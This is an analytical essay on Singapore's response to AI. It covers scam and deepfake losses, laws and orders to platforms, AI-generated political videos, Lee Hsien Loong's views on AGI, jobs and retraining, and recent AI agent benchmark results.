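Singapore's scam losses rose by about 70% in 2024 and have fallen since. The figures below come from the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025* and *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026*.

| Period | Scam cases | Amount lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46,563 | S$651.8 million |
| 2024 | 51,501 | S$1,112.4 million |
| 2025 | 37,308 | S$913.1 million |
| January to June 2026 | 16,821 | S$410.6 million |

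Four huge cases made up S$237.9 million of the 2024 losses, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025). Without them, the 2024 losses would have been about S$875 million, less than the full total for 2025. The fall in the number of cases is therefore better evidence of progress than the fall in losses.

None of these figures counts deepfake scams separately. The closest category is the impersonation of government officials, in which victims lost S$151.3 million in 2024, S$242.9 million in 2025 and S$90.8 million in the first half of 2026. It is a poor measure of deepfake losses because these scams typically start with an ordinary phone call from someone claiming to work for a bank, an insurer or a phone company, who passes the victim on to a fake official. The scammer doesn't need AI to pose as an official whose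 voice the victim has never heard.

Members of parliament have asked for a count of deepfake cases at least twice. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Number of Deepfake-Related Scams* (2024), the minister, K Shanmugam, said that the police did not track them but that the number of reports alleging deepfakes was "not high". In the ministry's *Reports and enforcement actions involving AI-generated deepfake content impersonating public figures* (2026), he explained that identifying AI-made content usually takes a detailed forensic examination, which an investigation may not need and which may not settle the question. That is a fair reason not to publish a confirmed total, but the police could still count the reports in which victims mention a deepfake. They must have had some idea of that number in 2024 to say it was not high. Without a count, it is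 hard to tell whether warnings like Lee's have made any difference.

### Laws and orders to platforms

The government already had two laws it could use against deepfakes. Under POFMA, a minister can order a correction if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and a correction is in the public interest. The Online Criminal Harms Act of 2023 is more useful against scams. It lets the police order a platform to block content in Singapore if they reasonably suspect it is part of a scam or preparation for one. They do not have to show that anyone used AI.

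On 15 October 2024, Parliament passed an election law banning online content that realistically shows a candidate saying or doing something he or she did not. The ban applies whether the maker used AI or ordinary editing, and whether the content helps or hurts the candidate. Chin (2024) reported in *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections* that social media services that fail to comply face fines of up to S$1 million. Other offenders face a fine of up to S$1,000, a year in jail or both. Memes, cartoons and private messages are exempt.

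The ban runs only from the formal calling of an election to the close of polling, so it would not have applied when Lee gave any of his three warnings in 2023 and 2024. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, said most AI-made content at the 2025 general election was light-hearted, Marketing-Interactive reported. The law may have deterred people from making anything worse, or few may have planned to.

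The government increasingly requires platforms to act against scams. The police disrupted about 2,000 Facebook advertisements and accounts impersonating office-holders between June 2024 and June 2025. In September 2025 they ordered Meta, Facebook's owner, to use stronger facial recognition against such fakes and to prioritise reports from users in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2025) sets a fine of up to S$1 million for failing to comply, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction. In November 2025 the police also ordered Apple and Google to stop scammers from posing as government agencies in their messaging apps.

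The order to Meta seems to have partly worked. Police saw fewer Facebook scams impersonating the listed office-holders, but scammers switched to people who were not on the list, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second order in January 2026 therefore covered the remaining office-holders, other people at high risk and, by the end of June, notable Facebook users in general. Because these orders were about Facebook, they could not stop scams on private Zoom calls. In August 2026 the police issued new codes of practice that also cover messaging and conferencing services, and the government has proposed raising the maximum penalty for platforms to S$10 million.

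An article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy (2026) criticises Singapore's laws for acting mostly after the harm is done, when people have seen and saved a fake. This is true of corrections and takedowns, but less true of facial recognition, which can catch a fake advertisement before many people see it. The article also warns against rules so broad that they restrict satire or art, and recommends concentrating on a few serious harms, such as scams, intimate images and political impersonation.

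### The videos about Lawrence Wong

The government does not always use its powers. From late 2025, YouTube channels put out hundreds of AI-made videos in Mandarin about Singapore. The broadcaster CNA analysed nearly 300 from more than 30 channels and found that seven in ten attacked Wong, with invented stories about plots against him. According to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore prime minister attacked by hundreds of Chinese-language fake AI videos*, which carried CNA's findings, the videos had millions of views, though experts thought bots might account for some of them. The videos relied on computer-generated voice-overs, so not all were deepfakes that put words in Wong's mouth. In *Speech by Fadli Fawzi On AI and Media Literacy*, Fawzi (2026) told parliament that a 20-minute video reportedly cost as little as one or two US dollars. At that price, 300 would cost no more than US$600.

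Fadli Fawzi, an opposition MP, asked why the government had not issued a POFMA order over a video of 17 January 2026 that claimed Wong's resignation was a foregone conclusion. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) explained in *MDDI's Response to PQ on POFMA Action On Allegedly AI-Generated YouTube Video* (2026) that Singaporeans would see that the stories were made up, the media had already reported the government's statement, and YouTube had removed most of the videos and accounts. The ministry admitted that similar ones had since reappeared.

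These are reasonable grounds for not chasing every video, but the point about Singaporeans leaves out viewers abroad. The subtitles were in traditional Chinese characters, which people read in Taiwan and Hong Kong, while Singapore uses simplified ones. The RSIS scholars had worried in Lee's case that foreigners might mistake a fake for the real thing. In July 2026 CNA's *AI-generated women are spreading disinformation about Singapore on TikTok* (2026) reported about 500 more videos on other channels with false or misleading claims about Singapore or Malaysia. They had over three million views in total.

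POFMA's critics have objected since 2019 that it lets ministers decide whether claims are false, including claims about their own government. The government's main reply is that the courts have the last word. Someone who receives an order can ask the minister to cancel it and, if that fails, appeal to the High Court. They have to comply in the meantime.

The objection is weaker for deepfakes in one respect, because whether Lee said certain words on a certain day is a much narrower question than whether a criticism of housing policy is accurate, and original footage can often settle it. The election law relies on this by giving significant weight to the candidate's own declaration, with penalties for lying. Louis Ng, an MP, pointed out that a candidate who benefits from a deepfake may not want to expose it, and Teo replied that other people could also ask for a review. Another MP, Yip Hon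 Weng, worried that broad terms such as "manipulated content" could lead to overreach. Teo answered that no part of the electorate, however small, should vote on the basis of a false representation.

Ministers still choose which falsehoods to act on, and their choice is no easier to check when the falsehood is a deepfake. In May 2026 Sylvia Lim, another opposition MP, asked whether the government tested videos on vulnerable groups before deciding that they were too obviously fake to need a POFMA order. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information replied in *MDDI's Response to PQ on Assessment of AI-generated Deepfake Political Videos* (2026) that the government weighs a range of factors in each case. The ministry accepted that some people are less confident at telling fact from falsehood online, and pointed to its classes for older people. It did not say whether it had tested the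 videos on anyone.

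## Lee as Senior Minister on jobs, AGI and China, 2024 to 2026

Lee's longer remarks on AI since he became Senior Minister have been answers to questions, usually about jobs. One of the longest came on 15 July 2025 at the annual dinner of the Economic Society of Singapore. A guest from GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, asked which skills young Singaporeans would need now that generative AI had arrived. Lee began his two-paragraph answer by admitting that he did not know for sure (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, *SM Lee Hsien Loong's Dialogue at the 69th Economic Society of Singapore*, 2025).

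Lee said AI was already making a big difference in some professions. He called it "very respectable" at medical diagnosis, very good at processing images and respectable at passing law exams. But he thought "the jury is still out" on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thought developers might achieve it just by adding processing power and data, or might need "further insights and breakthroughs" to go beyond what the statistical models of the time could produce.

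Lee had described the same two possibilities at the Bloomberg dinner in November 2023, so twenty months of better models had not moved him towards either. That was reasonable, because people who think more computing power will be enough and people who think the method will eventually stall both expect the models to keep improving for now. They disagree about where the improvement ends, and progress up to that point does not show who is right.

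His practical advice did not depend on the answer. Even if Singapore was not "generating the next DeepSeek", he said, it could use models from that Chinese developer and others to work more productively and deliver better services. Singapore Airlines is a precedent, since it built a large business on aircraft made in other countries. But unlike an airline that owns its planes, a bank that rents access to a foreign AI model over the internet could lose that access overnight. Lee did not discuss this risk, which is smaller for models that a company can download and run itself, as DeepSeek's can be.

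Lee's successor, Lawrence Wong, took the same position in June 2026. He told the Singapore Press Club that Singapore's advantage lay in being a place to test, refine and scale up AI applications, not in building the largest frontier models, according to The Online Citizen's *Wong positions Singapore as AI application hub as global order fractures* (2026).

### Retraining and the market

Lee expected some workers to keep their jobs and do them better with AI. Others would lose theirs and have to move up to a different job or into another industry. He said this would need a lot of government support, and that leaving it to the market would not work. The government would have to provide money, encouragement, "exhortation" and leadership by example.

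Lee had spent much of the evening defending markets. He had told the economists that a government can ignore economic principles but "cannot repeal an economic law". He opposed rent control because it leaves a city with fewer homes in worse repair. He also defended the auctions in which Singaporeans bid for certificates to own a car, and did not want cheaper certificates for deserving groups such as families. But he said the market falls short in health, education and housing, where Singapore had intervened "in massive ways" while trying to keep some incentive to be efficient.

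Lee gave water prices as an example of how he combined the two. He recalled that around 1997 he began raising the price of water from 50 cents to S$1.50 per cubic metre over two or three years, because new supplies were expensive. Households that would struggle to pay received a government grant towards their bills instead of cheaper water, and they could keep whatever they did not spend. A household with a S$20 grant that used 20 cubic metres would pay S$10 of its S$30 bill, but it would still save the full S$1.50 for each cubic metre it did not use. Lee wanted to help parents who need a car in the same way, with a bigger baby bonus instead of a cheaper certificate.

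Applied to AI, this approach would let companies automate jobs while the government spent public money on the workers who had held them. Lee did not draw this parallel, but it fits what he said about retraining, and Wong has since said something very similar. According to *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely* (Devaraj, 2026), Wong promised to protect workers but not every job, with the help of unions, fair rules on layoffs and support for retraining. In an August 2026 lecture in Kazakhstan, Lee still recommended combining strict market discipline with active government, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *李资政：新加坡再临转折点 须不断重塑经济保持团结* (2026).

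Economists have some standard explanations for why the market would provide too little retraining, though Lee gave none himself. A company that trains an employee may lose him or her to a rival, and a company about to lay people off gains little by paying to retrain them. The workers themselves may not be able to afford months without a salary. Public money helps with all of these problems, but not with the one Lee had just admitted, that nobody knows for sure which skills will be worth having.

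### Advice to students

A student taking a course on AI and robotics raised the same problem at the National University of Singapore (NUS) on 9 September 2025 and asked Lee for his advice for the young. In Prime Minister's Office Singapore's *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the NUS120 Kent Ridge Ministerial Forum 2025* (2025), Lee recommends mastering a discipline and being able to keep learning and using new tools. He says a programmer could write better code faster with an "AI companion", and where robots work beyond the factory floor, people could help train them and design the workflow.

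It is sensible advice for someone who cannot predict which skills will last. Both examples, though, assume that a person is still needed to work with the machine. Lee thought this would be true "for a very long time to come". He joked that when there was nothing left for people to do, everyone could lie flat (a Chinese expression for giving up on ambition), but at 73 he did not expect that day to come in his lifetime.

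This forecast was bolder than the one he gave the economists two months earlier. If more computing power might be enough to produce AGI, he had no firm basis for ruling out a world with very little work for people within about twenty years. He could have argued that people will still want human nurses and teachers, or that robots will lag behind software, but he did not say what kind of work he had in mind.

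Another student asked about a driverless car that must choose between hurting its passenger and killing a pedestrian. Lee talked instead about who would be responsible afterwards. He thought driverless cars would probably kill fewer people than human drivers do, because a computer does not get tired or drunk or look at its phone. But he said the remaining deaths would leave a painful "sense of injustice and lack of closure", because there would be no driver to blame. He mentioned a recent Xiaomi car accident that had killed three young women and caused an enormous debate in China.

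Lee was right that lower average risk does not settle the matter for the public. If driverless cars cut road deaths from 100 a year to 20, the 80 people saved will never know it, but the families of the 20 killed will know what killed them. Lee suggested that such a death might be "nobody's fault", but the law could still make the manufacturer or operator pay whenever its car kills someone, even if no one made a mistake. That would compensate the families, though perhaps without giving them the closure Lee was talking about. Singapore's 2019 framework for responsible AI had left legal liability to others, and Lee offered no solution in 2025, saying that Singapore would have to deal with these questions as the cars arrived.

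Lee said Singapore was trying to develop AI chatbots that would let pupils practise their mother tongues, which many now speak less than English. He was unsure how well they would hold pupils' interest, saying, "I do not know how interesting the chatbot is to chat with."

### Learning from China

Lee visited Guangxi and Shanghai from 18 to 22 May 2026, and on 21 May he toured a government-backed incubator for humanoid robots. A small robot made by the Chinese company Unitree took a few seconds to respond to his voice command, then stepped forward and held out an arm for a handshake. Other robots brewed him tea and gave him a health check, according to Dawn's *Chinese robotics incubator plans branch in Singapore* (2026).

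A demonstration for a visiting statesman is weak evidence of how well a robot would work in a hospital or an old person's flat. Singapore had arranged a better test in the Punggol Digital District, a business park in the north-east of the island, where Unitree and seven other firms were due to run large trials later that year. The incubator also planned to open a Singapore office as early as October.

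When Singapore journalists asked Lee the next day what he had learned from the trip, he said China was using AI "in a very extensive way" and was also thinking ahead about people who would need new jobs. He wanted Singapore to do both. The Star's *Singapore-China ties based on mutual benefit, with opportunities in AI, ageing* quotes him as saying that the Chinese were not finding it easy either, but knew that it had to be done. He also saw a commercial opportunity in attracting high-tech Chinese investment.

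The Star's report mentions no particular Chinese scheme for displaced workers that Lee wanted to copy, so his advice is hard to assess. The two things he admired can also conflict. Suppose AI will eliminate 20,000 jobs and a country can retrain 4,000 people a year. If the jobs disappear evenly over five years, everyone can start a course immediately. If they all disappear in the first year, 16,000 people have to wait, some of them for four years.

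Wong has put more emphasis on pace. In July 2025, the month of Lee's talk to the economists, he called AI "the defining technology of our time" but said Singapore would not "rush headlong" into adopting it everywhere. *3 key-takeaways from PM Lawrence Wong’s dialogue at the IPS-SBF Conference*, in the ruling party's magazine Petir, adds that he wanted government, employers and unions to redesign jobs, retrain workers and "pace out" the changes. In June 2026 he argued that Singapore was small enough to guide AI so that it complements workers, the newspaper Tabla reported. This approach may work for employers in Singapore, but the government cannot control foreign competitors, and a company that waits for its staff to finish retraining could lose customers to a rival that did not wait. Lee would presumably take this risk seriously, since he had warned in 2024 that rival ports were catching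 up or pulling ahead.

### What AI has learned to do since

The strengths of AI that Lee listed in July 2025 (diagnoses, images, law exams) were mostly tasks in which a machine answers a question. Employers usually pay for finished work, which is harder to produce. Three months later, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published *Remote Labor Index*, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent's work was at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of the projects.

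In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%. Two other leading models in the comparison, one from OpenAI and an earlier one from Anthropic, scored about 21%, which would have been very surprising a year before.

The methods of 2025 had clearly not reached their limit. When Lee said "the jury is still out", he was asking whether more computing power and data would be enough for AGI or whether it needed new ideas, not predicting that AI was about to stall. A score cannot answer that question, because it does not show which of the two produced the gain. A score of 41.3% also falls short of AGI, since the best model still did worse than the professional on most projects and the index leaves out work that people cannot do remotely. But it is much harder to treat AGI as a distant possibility now than when Lee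 spoke.

The effect on jobs depends on costs as well as the score. Suppose a client could pay a freelancer S$500 for a project, or first pay S$20 for an AI agent to try it and S$50 to have the result checked. If the agent fails, the client then hires the freelancer.

| Agent's success rate | Client's average cost per project | Projects left for the freelancer |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | S$500 | 100 in 100 |
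| 2.5% | about S$558 | 97 or 98 in 100 |
| 41.3% | about S$364 | 59 in 100 |

At the 2025 rate, trying the agent wastes money. It starts to save money at a success rate of 14%, and at the 2026 rate the client saves more than a quarter. The costs are invented, and clients might order more projects if they were cheaper, so freelancers would not necessarily lose 40% of their income. But the example shows how a technology can go from useless to disruptive in a year while still failing more often than it succeeds.

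Besides completing projects, employees also deal with colleagues, remember what went wrong last time and take the blame. The index does not measure whether AI can do these things, so 41.3% should not be read as the share of jobs that AI can take over. Singapore still has reason to pay attention. Much of its employment is in finance, professional services, software and similar desk work, according to Singapore Management University research cited in The Straits Times' *Can Singapores protect every worker doctrine take on AI* (2026).

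AI may hurt beginners first, because they often do the routine parts of a project, which are the easiest to automate, and they learn the trade by doing them. On 12 October 2026, Wong warned employers not to "automate away the learning" that comes from routine work, according to CNA's *Singapore government worried AI may break 'bottom rung' of career ladder* (2026). He also wanted companies to mentor junior staff, and he wanted students to keep basic skills such as mathematics, according to Devaraj (2026) in *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*.

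Lee's advice to the NUS students does not address this difficulty. A young programmer must be able to tell good code from bad to use an AI companion well, and programmers have mostly learned that by writing a lot of code themselves. An employer who pays for a beginner's years of practice may also lose the benefit to the next employer, so here too there is a case against leaving training to the market. The Straits Times commentary proposes temporary help for such employers, including internships funded jointly by government and industry and a hiring credit for firms that take on new graduates.

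### Wong and Lee on losing control

In 2026 Wong also spoke about the risk of humans losing control of AI. On 22 September he wrote on social media that AI "must always remain under human control and oversight", according to AsiaOne's *AI holds huge promise, but humans must stay in control* (2026). On 8 October he told a conference of chief executives how he thought countries should deal with the risk of powerful, autonomous AI systems going rogue. CNA's *‘No boom is forever’* (2026) mentions this alongside his warning that the AI boom would not last.

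In June he called a global framework for AI development "a tall order", since the United States and China were unlikely to agree on one soon. By November he was asking for closer cooperation on AI with China and for the United Nations' support in adopting the technology responsibly, according to *AI can unlock opportunities for ASEAN and China* (Shah, 2026), a report from a summit of South-east Asian leaders in Manila.

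Lee had raised loss of control first, in his post about the Bletchley summit and at the Bloomberg dinner in November 2023. He did not mention it in his later remarks on AI at the Economic Society, at NUS and in Shanghai. Those remarks are a small part of what he has said in two and a half years as Senior Minister, so he may have returned to it elsewhere.

At the Regional Outlook Forum, an annual conference on South-east Asia, on 8 January 2026, a researcher asked Lee how governments could hold unelected "tech titans" to account. Lee replied that they should first keep money out of politics, and pointed to Singapore's limit on election spending, which he put at about S$5 per voter. He does not mention AI in *SM Lee Hsien Loong at the Regional Outlook Forum 2026 Dialogue* (Prime Minister's Office Singapore, 2026). He explained how a parliament can stay independent enough to regulate a rich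 company, but not what it should require of one that builds dangerous AI. Ten months later, he gave one of Australia's Boyer Lectures, on the country's ties with Asia, and named the digital economy as an area for cooperation (Wong Pei Ting, *Australia should deepen ties with Asia to give itself more room*, 2026).

Lee may leave such matters to the Prime Minister, but the questions he was asked are a likelier explanation. The guest from GIC and the student at NUS asked how people would earn a living, and he answered them. He did tell the NUS students that Singapore has to deal with other countries as one, through a Prime Minister who "speaks with authority for Singapore". But he still speaks at length about Taiwan, tariffs and the American intervention in Venezuela, which are at least as delicate.
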